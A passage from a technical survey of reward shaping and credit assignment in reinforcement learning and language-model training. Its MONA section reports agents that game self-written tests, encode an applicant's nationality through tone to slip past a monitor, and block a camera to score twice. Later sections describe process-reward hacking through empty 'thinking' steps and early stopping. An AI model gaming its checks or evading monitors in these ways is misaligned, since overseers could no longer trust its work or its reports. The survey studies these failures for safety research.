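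Mistakes in Φ make no difference over a full episode, where the final score is zero, but they can decide the outcome over a short horizon. The next table compares the two openings at γ = 0.9, with the verdict as the only real reward. It omits the last term, which both openings share. "Visible quality" is the score from the shaping section, which gives the careful report nothing until step 3. The "correct score" is V*, the best return still achievable.

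| Steps counted | Showy, visible quality | Careful, visible quality | Showy, correct score | Careful, correct score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.20 | 0 | 5.83 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 6.48 | 0 | 5.83 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 7.29 | 5.83 | 7.29 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 7.29 | 5.83 | 7.29 |

The learner makes the right choice looking only one step ahead if it uses the correct score, but it has to look at least three steps ahead if it uses visible quality. If the score is never wrong by more than ε, the comparison between two plans is off by at most 2γ^h ε, which shrinks as the horizon h grows. This error at the end of the horizon is the bias Canonaco and colleagues describe for time limits, except that here it affects every decision.

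Without any score, a short horizon can make an agent lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. In an example from *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode lasts H + 3 steps. Greedy actions earn H + 1 points and then incur a penalty of M at the end, while a patient agent finishes with 0. A learner that counts rewards only up to the horizon H ignores the penalty, so it chooses the greedy actions however large M is.

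*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shortens the horizon to speed up learning, and uses a guess at each state's value to cover what lies beyond it. Lowering the discount factor alone amounts to guessing zero for every state. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, the shorter horizon made learning faster when combined with a useful guess. The method works better with guesses that are too low than too high, which makes sense because a short-sighted learner heads for states whose values are guessed too high. Low guesses can still mislead the learner if they are too low by different amounts. For example, the careful opening in the table would lose at short horizons even if the showy one had its correct score.

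Most practical algorithms have no sharp cut-off. In the version of PPO that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, with their settings, the weight given to later events halves about every 11 steps, in episodes of up to 324 steps. PPO also uses its own estimate of what comes later. If that estimate has been trained to subtract the potential, shaping leaves the updates unchanged. A bad score therefore does most of its damage while the estimate is still inaccurate, particularly early in training.

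### MONA: short-sighted on purpose

Under a short horizon, the score largely decides what the agent learns to do. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a safety measure against *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The paper focuses on hacking that takes several steps, such as blocking a sensor and then exploiting the blind spot. Each step may look harmless, and a human overseer may never notice the plan. Ordinary training still reinforces the first step because it makes a later reward possible.

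MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training treats each step separately and looks for the action that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the *approval*, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or even a research team that spends weeks on the question. But the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

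This is the one-step case of the formula above, with the overseer's forecast in place of the discounted score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the forecast equals the best return still achievable. If the forecast equals the return an expert would achieve from that point, the agent does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore do better than imitation, even though the only foresight the agent gets from training comes from the overseer.

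Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It does have an incentive to influence the approval that action receives, for example by making the action look better than it is. They therefore leave single-step hacking to other methods, arguing that one step gives an agent fewer ways to deceive and is easier to check.

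### The three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in each environment. In the two language-model tasks, both methods received the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

| Environment | Steps | Possible hack | Ordinary training | MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
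| Test-driven development | 2 | Write trivial tests, then code that passes only those | High measured reward, poor code | Lower measured reward, better code |
| Loan applications | 2 | Hide the applicant's nationality in a summary | Scores above 0.4, the limit without nationality | Scores about 0.4 |
| Camera Dropbox | Up to 50 | Block a camera, then score twice | 91.5% hacking | 0.0% hacking |

In the test-driven development experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem, then earns reward for writing code that passes them. Another copy of the model grades the tests for correctness but not for how much they cover, and this grade counts a tenth as much as the code's reward. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten runs per method.

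After about 500 training steps, ordinary training produced blatant hacks. When asked to sort a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list, and its tests had been more varied from early on.

A made-up example shows why the horizon matters. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.09 for writing thorough tests or 0.08 for writing easy ones, then a second reward equal to the fraction of those tests its code passes. If the code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones, the totals are 0.79 and 1.08, so ordinary training favours easy tests. MONA trains the first step on the first reward alone, so it favours thorough tests.

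The loan task tests whether an agent can get information past a monitor. The agent summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. The monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicts the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.4.

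Both agents kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 1. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained agent's reward fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same. The first agent had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and to base its decision on the tone. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still conveyed it through tone instead. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so the monitor may have had little to do with this.

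Camera Dropbox is a small grid in which the agent should push only one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push both in and score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. With a perfect forecast, looking one step ahead gave the intended behaviour, and longer horizons led to more hacking. With noisier forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

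In another test, an agent that always hacked at the start stopped hacking after it was trained with MONA, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

A longer horizon isn't always more effective. Farquhar and colleagues construct a task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly. They also expected ordinary training to produce collusion in an auction between two agents. It didn't, so they could not show a benefit from MONA there.

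### What MONA requires of the overseer

MONA works only if the overseer rates the good action at least slightly higher than the first step of a hack. In episode 43 of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the agent would avoid easy tests if the first reward depended only on whether the tests were correct. Easy tests would then get the same reward as thorough ones. Lindner answered that MONA would give the agent no incentive either way in that case, but he thought the grading model probably rated more comprehensive tests slightly higher despite its instructions. The team had not tried a reward for correctness alone.

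The same grader failed to prevent hacking under ordinary training, so the horizon mattered. But the experiment doesn't show that MONA would work with an overseer who doesn't prefer good tests.

Some agents also found a single-step hack, writing code that listed the expected answer to each test. Lindner said this happened more often under ordinary training and that a penalty for long code prevented it.

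The ban on using real consequences mattered. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. They used the result of that decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and loan decisions again depended on nationality. Training was still myopic, but the approval now rewarded the outcome of the hack.

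### The cost in capability and the evidence so far

An agent trained with MONA misses good plans that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at first but proved brilliant. MONA would probably not have reinforced it. In Go, this would only hurt performance, because the rules define winning exactly. Missing such plans may be worth it when rewards are unreliable. In test-driven development, for example, the MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could usually detect and fix those systems' hacks.

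The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by agents, but there is little evidence from replications. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) recalculated the main result from the original team's released data. Ordinary PPO training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. This confirms the reported contrast, but Heath did not carry out an independent full-scale training run. Heath reran only the simpler version without a neural network and did not test the two language-model environments.

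Heath also replaced the perfect forecast with learned ones, which are closer to what a developer would have. Two small classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and to a hack, and the difference between these estimates was used as the approval. In the best run there was no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may not have learned much. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most configurations had only one run. The result therefore shows little about whether learned approval is safe or how capable an agent could become with more training.

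### The dispute over myopic training

Richard Ngo criticised the general approach in a 2020 essay, *Arguments against myopic training*, which Farquhar and colleagues cite. He first argues that it demands more of the supervisor, who has to understand in advance why an action will succeed instead of only recognising success afterwards. A short program can determine who won a game of Go, but nobody could have scored AlphaGo's best moves beforehand. Outcomes help with everyday tasks too, since it is easier to judge a speech after hearing how the audience reacted.

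Defenders of myopic training reply that forecasts are unavoidable when consequences take decades to appear. They also hope to make the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by letting a person work with several copies of the model. If that succeeds, the agent can outperform humans without outperforming its overseer. Ngo agrees that some forecasting is unavoidable but sees no reason to give up using outcomes where they are available.

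His next argument is that the same incentives can arise under either kind of training. Take any approval function M(s, a) and define the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max_{a′} M(s′, a′)

An ordinary agent trained on R has M as its optimal Q-function, so it prefers the same actions as a myopic agent trained on M. In the report example with γ = 1, approvals of 10 for every careful step and 8 for every showy step convert back to verdicts of 10 and 8 at the end. This reverses the ideal shaping described in the earlier section. If planning ahead helps the ordinary agent choose well, it helps the myopic one too, so myopic training doesn't guarantee that an agent thinks only about the present. Both sides of the dispute accept this.

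The equivalence weakens the case for MONA less than it may seem, because a developer would not normally use R as the reward. R subtracts the highest approval available in the next state. In test-driven development, this would cancel whatever the agent could gain at step 2 by writing easy tests at step 1. But to calculate R, the developer would have to know how exploitable each set of tests was, whereas MONA removes the incentive to write easy tests without requiring that knowledge.

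Ngo accepts that the equivalence fails if an agent can tamper with its own training, because an ordinary agent then has an incentive to reach situations where it can raise its reward, while a myopic one does not. He doubts this matters much in practice. An agent is unlikely to discover by accident how to alter its training code, and one that alters it deliberately already has the intentions that training was supposed to prevent. This argument is weaker for the hacks in MONA's experiments, where ordinary exploration was enough for agents to learn to write easy tests and block a camera.

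Ngo's hardest objection concerns manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine how the book will continue. If the imagined propaganda is persuasive, or the supervisor thinks it will help the book sell, the first paragraph earns more approval. Ngo argues that a supervisor who can't foresee the later paragraphs in detail can't train the agent to carry out complex plans, while one who can foresee them can be influenced by them.

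Lindner's general answer to Filan was that a hack would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest plan, and that the hacks an AI system is likely to discover usually look strange. A related reply is that a small mistake in an ordinary reward can make a harmful plan the best one, because training searches for the plan with the highest total, while a small mistake in approval makes only a single action look somewhat too good. A harmful plan would therefore require many mistakes in approval that happen to fit together.

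Ngo responds that these mistakes are not independent. If the overseer wrongly believes that the finished novel will be good, every paragraph that leads to it receives too much approval. This seems to be the central issue, because myopic training protects well when the overseer can judge each action largely on its own, but much less when every judgment depends on the same imagined future.

One compromise is to wait until the episode is over and then give each action its own approval. This makes the overseer's job easier, but Ngo warns that an agent that has misled the overseer by the end will receive approval for every step that led there. The failed loan experiment, where approval came from a trial run, supports this concern. MONA's language-model environments don't test how well overseers can grade text when they have to imagine what the agent will write later, because their overseers graded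 short pieces of text directly.

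## Token-level credit in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but a reward model or an automatic checker usually scores only the finished response. Several methods spread this score over the tokens, and most are claimed to leave the best policy unchanged. Adding up the token rewards is a quick test of that claim, and some methods fail it.

### The response as an episode

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes training as a process in which the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The episode ends when the model produces a stop marker or reaches its length limit. Appending a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the only randomness in an episode comes from the model's choice of tokens. Because the state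 contains the whole history, the reward for a token can depend on anything the model wrote earlier. An older approach treats the complete response as a single action, which rules out feedback on individual tokens.

Training usually sets γ to 1. Nath, Garakani and colleagues (2026) call this standard for language models in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, and Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) justify it in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* by the limited length of responses. At γ = 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token response would be credited with about 0.004% of the response's score.

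Many training runs also include a small penalty at every token, which keeps the model close to its starting point:

−λ log [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)]

Here π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies at every step but contains no information about the score.

For a prompt x and a response y with score R(x, y), spreading the score is safe if the step rewards add up to

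R(x, y) + b(x)

where b may depend on the prompt but not on the response. The model doesn't choose its prompts, so b shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, and the equal-totals proof from return decomposition applies. Multiplying every score by the same positive number is also harmless, unless training includes the penalty above. The score would then count for more relative to the penalty, and the best policy could drift further from the starting model.

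### Attention weights

Most reward models are transformers, which calculate attention weights that determine how much each token feeds into the output. Chan and colleagues take the weights α_t from the last layer, average them over its attention heads and rescale them to add up to 1 over the response. Each token then receives α_t · R(x, y), where R(x, y) is the reward model's score for the whole response. The last token also receives the original score, so the total is 2R(x, y). In a second version, a fraction w of the score is divided among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights and the last token receives the rest, so the total is wR + (1 − w)R = R.

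Both versions pass the test, although doubling the score weakens the penalty for drifting. Chan and colleagues' proof instead uses potential-based shaping, and it has two gaps. Their potential rises to R(x, y) at the end instead of returning to zero, which adds the second R. It also depends on the score of the finished response, which a half-written text doesn't determine unless the policy is fixed and deterministic. The equal-totals argument avoids both problems and also covers w = 1, which their proof does not.

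It's less clear that attention shows which tokens deserve the credit. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that attention-based credit did worse than plain PPO on question answering. Koo and colleagues found that it did better on helpful dialogue, raising the average reward from 5.94 to 6.24. In product search, Nath and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.078 between attention weights and how well each phrase worked as a search query by itself. Their own measure, which tests how much a phrase improves the results when added to neighbouring phrases, had a correlation of 0.289.

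Koo and colleagues use SHAP and LIME, which hide parts of a text and measure how the score changes. They convert these estimates into positive shares that add up to 1, so the total reward stays the same. But if the whole response scored above zero, the conversion also gives positive credit to tokens that lowered the score. In the dialogue test, SHAP alone barely changed the average reward, at 5.91, but raised the win rate against the starting model from 48.7% to 54.0%.

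### Increments in the reward model's score

RED runs the reward model on every partial response and gives each token the change in score, much as RUDDER does with its forecasts:

r_t = R(x, y up to t) − R(x, y up to t − 1)

Li and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes", which determines most of the score, so that token gets the largest reward. The rewards add up to R(x, y) − R(x, nothing). The second term is the score of the prompt alone, which is constant for each prompt, so RED passes the test.

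What a token's update depends on is the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, which is

R(x, y) − R(x, y up to t − 1)

Without RED, the return for each token would be R(x, y). RED subtracts the score of the text so far as a baseline, which can reduce noise if that score is accurate and add noise if it isn't.

There is little reason to expect an ordinary reward model's outputs to be accurate before the last token, because training uses only the output at that token. Nikulkov tested whether seven of these models could identify the better of two responses from the first half of each. They were right between 48% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. RED nevertheless improved on plain PPO in question answering with all three language models that Li and colleagues tested. The gains were smaller with RLOO, an algorithm that already uses the scores of other responses as a baseline.

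### Temporally coherent reward models

Nikulkov trains the reward model so that its partial scores mean something. Write r_k for the output after token k and r_K for the output at the end. Training adds two terms to the usual loss on human comparisons:

Lookahead = Σ_k (r_k − fixed(r_K))², for every k before the end

Smoothness = Σ_k (r_{k−1} − fixed(r_k))²

"Fixed" marks a target that training doesn't adjust. The main models give lookahead a weight of 0.01 and smoothness a weight of 0.1.

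Lookahead works because the mean of a set of outcomes is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. Suppose half of all responses with a certain opening get a final score of 2 and the other half get 8. The reward model's input is only the opening, so it has to give one number m for both. The average of (m − 2)² and (m − 8)² is smallest at m = 5, the expected final score.

Smoothness, introduced in the section on smoothness priors, makes each output the average of the possible next outputs. Applying this rule backward from the end makes every output equal the expected final score too. Lookahead corresponds to Monte Carlo value learning and smoothness to temporal-difference learning, with the model's own final score as the reward.

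The next table shows how often reward models picked the better of two responses.

| Base model | Half read, ordinary | Half read, coherent | All read, ordinary | All read, coherent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

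Nikulkov summarises the gain as a rise from 50% to as much as 88.9%, but the two figures come from different models. The largest model started at 60.1%, and one of the smallest hardly improved. The weights also need to be chosen carefully, because accuracy on complete responses fell from 92.6% to 72.8% with lookahead alone at a weight of 1.

ProcessBench is a harder test, in which a model must find the first mistake in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines the accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. A coherent model with 8 billion parameters, trained only on whether final answers were right, averaged 44.9%. The best other model trained on the same kind of data reached 43.2%, and attention-based credit reached 24.7%. Among models trained on labels for each step, one with 72 billion parameters reached 78.3% and one with 7 billion reached 73.5%, so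 size explains little of the gap between step-labelled and coherent models. Coherent scores therefore recover some information about individual steps, but much less than step labels provide.

The expected final score also depends on who writes the rest of the response. Suppose an opening contains a mistake that a careful writer corrects 80% of the time and a careless writer 20% of the time. If a corrected response scores 10 and an uncorrected one 0, the opening's expected score is 8 with the careful writer and 2 with the careless one. The reward model learns from the writers in its training data, but during reinforcement learning the policy writes the rest, and the policy keeps changing as it trains. So a low score for a partial response may only mean that the writers in the data rarely recovered from such an opening.

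Nikulkov acknowledges this and finds that a change of data hurts partial scores about as much as final ones. A coherent model trained on one set of comparisons and tested on another fell from 84.6% to 58.0% on half-read responses and from 92.1% to 62.6% on complete ones. The partial scores are also only approximately equal to the expected final score. In particular, the score often jumps at the stop marker, because until then the response could still add something right or wrong. If training rewarded each token by the change in score at that token, the stop marker would receive the whole jump.

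Nikulkov's reinforcement learning experiments gave the full score at the last token, rather than in increments, and used the partial scores as PPO's value estimates. With the settings in those experiments, a token's advantage is the final score minus the partial score just before it, which is also what RED's rewards add up to from that token on. Using one frozen model for both the scores and the value estimates cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. The quality of the responses didn't improve. In a version that trained a small add-on for the value estimates, an AI judge preferred the resulting language model 33.7% of the time and the ordinary one 34.3%.

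### RREDCoT

*RREDCoT* (June 2026) applies return decomposition to the long reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It splits the reasoning into segments and measures, after each one, how likely the model would be to answer correctly if it stopped there. It also measures how likely the model is to continue with a reference solution, as a stand-in for the value of further reasoning. A segment's raw share of the credit is the sum of the changes in these two probabilities.

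RREDCoT only has to evaluate existing text, so it uses much less compute than sampling. On one set of 500 problems, it took about 0.3 GPU-hours, while estimating the same values by writing 20 continuations from each point took about 80. However, it needs a reference solution. Without one, it can use the model's own correct answers, but only if the model sometimes succeeds.

### Normalization in GRPO

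GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage Â, measured relative to the response's group. Each token's update is proportional to Â times the token's weight, σ_t. In standard GRPO, σ_t is 1 divided by the length of the response, so the weights in a response sum to 1. The variant Dr. GRPO instead divides by the maximum allowed length, and the variant BNPO divides by the number of tokens in the batch. Under both variants, a response four times as long as another has four times the total weight.

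*RREDCoT* claims that these variants change the optimal policy because their weights don't add up to 1, which breaks return equivalence. This argument treats σ_t · Â as a reward, but it is a weight on an update. A reward at one token would also count towards the updates of all earlier tokens, because they helped bring it about, whereas σ_t affects only its own token's update.

The right baseline for comparison is the REINFORCE formula from the first section, which multiplies every token's term by the full verdict, so a longer response has more terms and a larger total. Dividing everything by the same constant makes the update smaller without changing its direction, but dividing each response by its own length changes the direction. The table shows σ_t · Â for responses of 500 and 2,000 tokens, with a maximum length of 2,000 and an advantage of 1 or −1.

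| Response | Standard GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, 500 tokens | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.0020 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |

On average, standard GRPO trains the model as if each advantage were divided by the length of the response, so it favors short right answers and, among wrong answers, long ones. It therefore seems that standard GRPO can change the optimal policy, while Dr. GRPO preserves it. The difference matters less where the model can learn to answer correctly every time, because once it does, all advantages in a group are zero.

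Nath and colleagues describe the same length bias and try to remove it. They give each token a share of the advantage, then multiply each share by the response length. But their training objective divides by that length, so the weights still add up to 1, as in standard GRPO. The length bias therefore remains, which undermines their claim that the method preserves the optimal policy. The method did learn faster than GRPO in a fashion search task, reaching its target quality in about 400 steps instead of more than 800.

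RREDCoT's own weights don't always meet its condition either. In the main experiment, the method divides the raw shares by the sum of their absolute values, so the weights add up to less than 1 when any share is negative. For example, weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 add up to 0.6.

That experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 500 steps with each method. The table gives its accuracy on five sets of math problems, three of them from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

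| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Minerva | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 69.2% | 42.9% | 26.7% | 90.6% | 78.1% |
| GRPO | 85.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% | 91.5% | 80.4% |
| RREDCoT | 90.8% | 58.3% | 47.5% | 93.5% | 82.3% |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO on four sets and slightly worse on AIME 2025. The models answered each of the 30 problems in an AIME set eight times, so RREDCoT trailed by about 4 answers out of 240 on AIME 2025 and led by about 14 on AIME 2024. GRPO used twice RREDCoT's learning rate because it performed worse at the lower one, which is fair if both were equally well tuned. RREDCoT also needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, and the comparison doesn't show how GRPO would have done with the same amount.

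### A bonus for good reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, add a reward for the quality of the reasoning. They train a model on pairs of correct solutions to prefer the one with more efficient and coherent reasoning. Its score q, squeezed between 0 and 1, then enters the reward as

r = v · (0.8 + 0.2q)

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their theorem states that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as v alone.

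Two correct responses, one with q = 0.9 and the other with q = 0.3, are enough to test the theorem. Both would earn 1 under v alone, so a policy could choose either. The new reward gives them 0.98 and 0.86, which makes only the first optimal.

The proof treats the bonus as a potential-based shaping term and sums it over the steps. With γ = 1, everything cancels except the final potential, which is q for a correct response. The shaping theorem requires the final potential to be zero, or the same for every response, but here it differs between correct responses. The potential also depends on whether the final answer is correct, which is not a property of a partial response.

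The change can favour a less accurate policy. Suppose one policy is correct 85% of the time with q = 0.1, and another is correct 80% of the time with q = 0.9. Their expected rewards are 0.85 × 0.82 ≈ 0.70 and 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 0.78, so training favours the second. But every correct answer earns between 0.8 and 1, so the new best policy is at least 80% as accurate as the old one.

In practice, the bonus raised average accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points over training on correctness alone, for each of three language models and on both science and mathematics benchmarks. The bonus is also meant to make the model prefer some correct solutions over others, which a truly invariant version couldn't do at the optimum. The scheme makes more sense as a deliberate change of goal that happens to help learning than as shaping.

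### Adding up step scores

The methods above divide a single score. A *process reward model* instead scores each reasoning step separately, and the sum of these scores need not match a score for the whole response. Training on the sum therefore introduces a new objective, which the model can increase by writing more steps that score well.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how this goes wrong. The paper's process reward model learned from human labels of whether each step was correct. In one example, a language model writes three steps of thinking about how to approach a problem, then a six-step solution that reaches the wrong answer. The table shows each step's score and the return from that step onwards under three rules, before training subtracts a baseline.

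| Step | Score | Sum | Exact minimum | Softened minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
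| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, training makes the thinking steps more likely and the solution steps less likely. The model would have earned 2.71 by stopping after step 3, more than the 2.54 it earned by attempting the problem. Cheng and colleagues report that models trained this way learned to write thinking steps without solving anything, and that training collapsed almost immediately.

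Their alternative scores a response by its worst step. Every step up to the worst one has that minimum as its return, and later steps have zero. To implement this, they multiply each step score r_i by a weight

exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

and let the training program add up the results as usual. As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. The weighted rewards then add up to the minimum, so despite the paper's title, the method still sums its rewards. What changes is the total, which extra good steps can no longer raise.

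A higher temperature weakens this protection. For example, a response with one step scored 0.97 and one scored −0.70 has a total of −0.44 at T = 1, the temperature used in the example above. Adding ten more steps scored 0.97 raises the total to 0.43. At T = 0.1, the total is −0.70 with or without the added steps.

Even with the exact minimum, the model can score higher by not finishing. The three thinking steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full attempt. A response with fewer steps also has fewer chances to include a bad one. Cheng and colleagues list responses with one step or none among the kinds of reward hacking they observed, and they adjusted the baseline to counter the one-step kind.

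With the minimum, training on process rewards alone matched training on checked final answers with about 30% as many steps. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems produced the paper's best model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 53.3% accuracy on five benchmarks. This is consistent with the weakness above, since checking the final answer gives the model an incentive to reach one. But the checker marked some long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and these made training collapse within five updates.

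The sign of the step scores also matters. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) rewards each token with the log-probability it receives from a model trained on demonstrations. The paper shows that this reward equals a task reward plus changes in a value function, which cancel when summed over the response except for a constant that depends on the prompt. It therefore passes the sum test. But a log-probability is never positive, so an extra token can never raise the total. If the average is −1 per token, a response of 50 tokens earns −50 and one of 200 tokens earns −200. The recovered task reward favours short responses just as much, because its totals differ from these only by a constant for each prompt.

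To fix this, Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability under an earlier version of the same model, saved halfway through its training. The difference can be positive or negative, so an extra token no longer always lowers the total reward. However, the bias may now favor longer responses. On text a model writes itself, its average log-probability per token is at least as high as any other model's. Reinforcement learning starts from the fully trained model, so at first each extra token adds zero or more reward on average, and longer responses tend to receive more in total.

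## Turn-level credit for long-running agents

An agent with tools works in turns. In each turn, the language model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search or a command, and the environment returns a result. The methods in the previous section spread a score over text that the model wrote alone. With tools, much of the text comes from the environment, and a whole turn is a more natural unit of credit than a token. The three methods below all reward a turn for raising a progress score. They differ in whether these rewards cancel by the end of the episode, which changes what the agent learns to do.

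### Why a final score says little about a turn

Zhang gives typical lengths for four kinds of task, named here with a benchmark for each.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated housework and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Fixing issues in real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
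| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In runs like these, a few turns often decide the outcome, such as those where the agent chooses a debugging strategy or a search query. In most other turns, the agent takes an obvious next step or formats some output. A final score credits all turns equally.

A failed run may contain good decisions. Zhang distinguishes three kinds of failed run: the agent had enough information but chose badly, it had no way to get the information it needed, or it was right to explore but found nothing. Training on the final score penalises the agent in all three cases. In one study Zhang cites, agents trained this way settled into safe, repetitive behaviour.

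An agent's turn is harder to test by rerunning than plain text is, because a saved transcript doesn't restore the state of the environment. A website may have changed, or a tool call may fail the second time.

### TIPS: a more predictable answer

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, train agents to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The correct answers are known during training, so a second model, the teacher, can measure how predictable they are from the transcript so far. The teacher is a frozen copy of the agent, refreshed from time to time. If S_k is the transcript after turn k, the potential and the turn reward are

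Φ(S_k) = log(teacher's probability of giving an accepted answer after S_k)

r_k = α[Φ(S_k) − Φ(S_{k−1})]

Xie and colleagues choose α so that a typical turn reward is about 0.2 in size, compared with 1 for a correct final answer. They use γ = 1 and set the potential to zero at the end, so the turn rewards add up to −αΦ(S₀), which depends only on the question. This is potential-based shaping, so the best policy stays the same.

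Suppose α = 0.1 and the log-probability of the answer starts at −8. A useful search raises it to −2, and a useless one leaves it at −8.

| Behaviour | Search turn | Answer turn | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful search, then answer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Useless search, then answer | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Answer at once | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The useful search earns more in its own turn. But Xie and colleagues train on complete returns, and the return from the search turn onwards is 0.8 plus the final score in both cases, so a good search gets no extra credit in a run that fails anyway. The returns differ in the answer turn, where a wrong answer gets 0.2 after the useful search and 0.8 after the useless one, so failure from a strong position counts as worse in training. The potential works as a baseline, as it does for shaping in general.

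The agent can search at most four times. For the guarantee to hold, the potential must also go to zero when a run reaches that limit without an answer. If the potential stayed at its last value, the run would total 0.6 after the useful search and 0 after the useless one, instead of 0.8 in both cases. This would penalise the agent for running out of searches, and the penalty would be largest when it had found the least.

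Averaged over seven sets of questions, a model with 7 billion parameters gave exactly the right answer 41.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% for PPO trained on the final outcome alone. A model with 3 billion parameters did so 33.6% of the time, compared with 30.2% for PPO. When Xie and colleagues replaced the teacher with either of two other models, the larger agent's accuracy fell to 30.0% or 29.0%, well below plain PPO. This is another case where shaping that preserves the best policy still damages learning. Both replacement teachers were at least as good at the task as the agent, and Xie and colleagues conclude that it is more important for a teacher to resemble the agent than to be strong.

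### TRACE: closing the remaining gap

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a similar measure for harder searches of up to 60 tool calls. Their reference model is a frozen copy of the agent from before training. Let ℓ_k be the average log-probability per token that it gives the correct answer after turn k. The remaining gap and the credit for turn k are

d_k = −ℓ_k + 0.1

δ_k = log(d_{k−1} / d_k)

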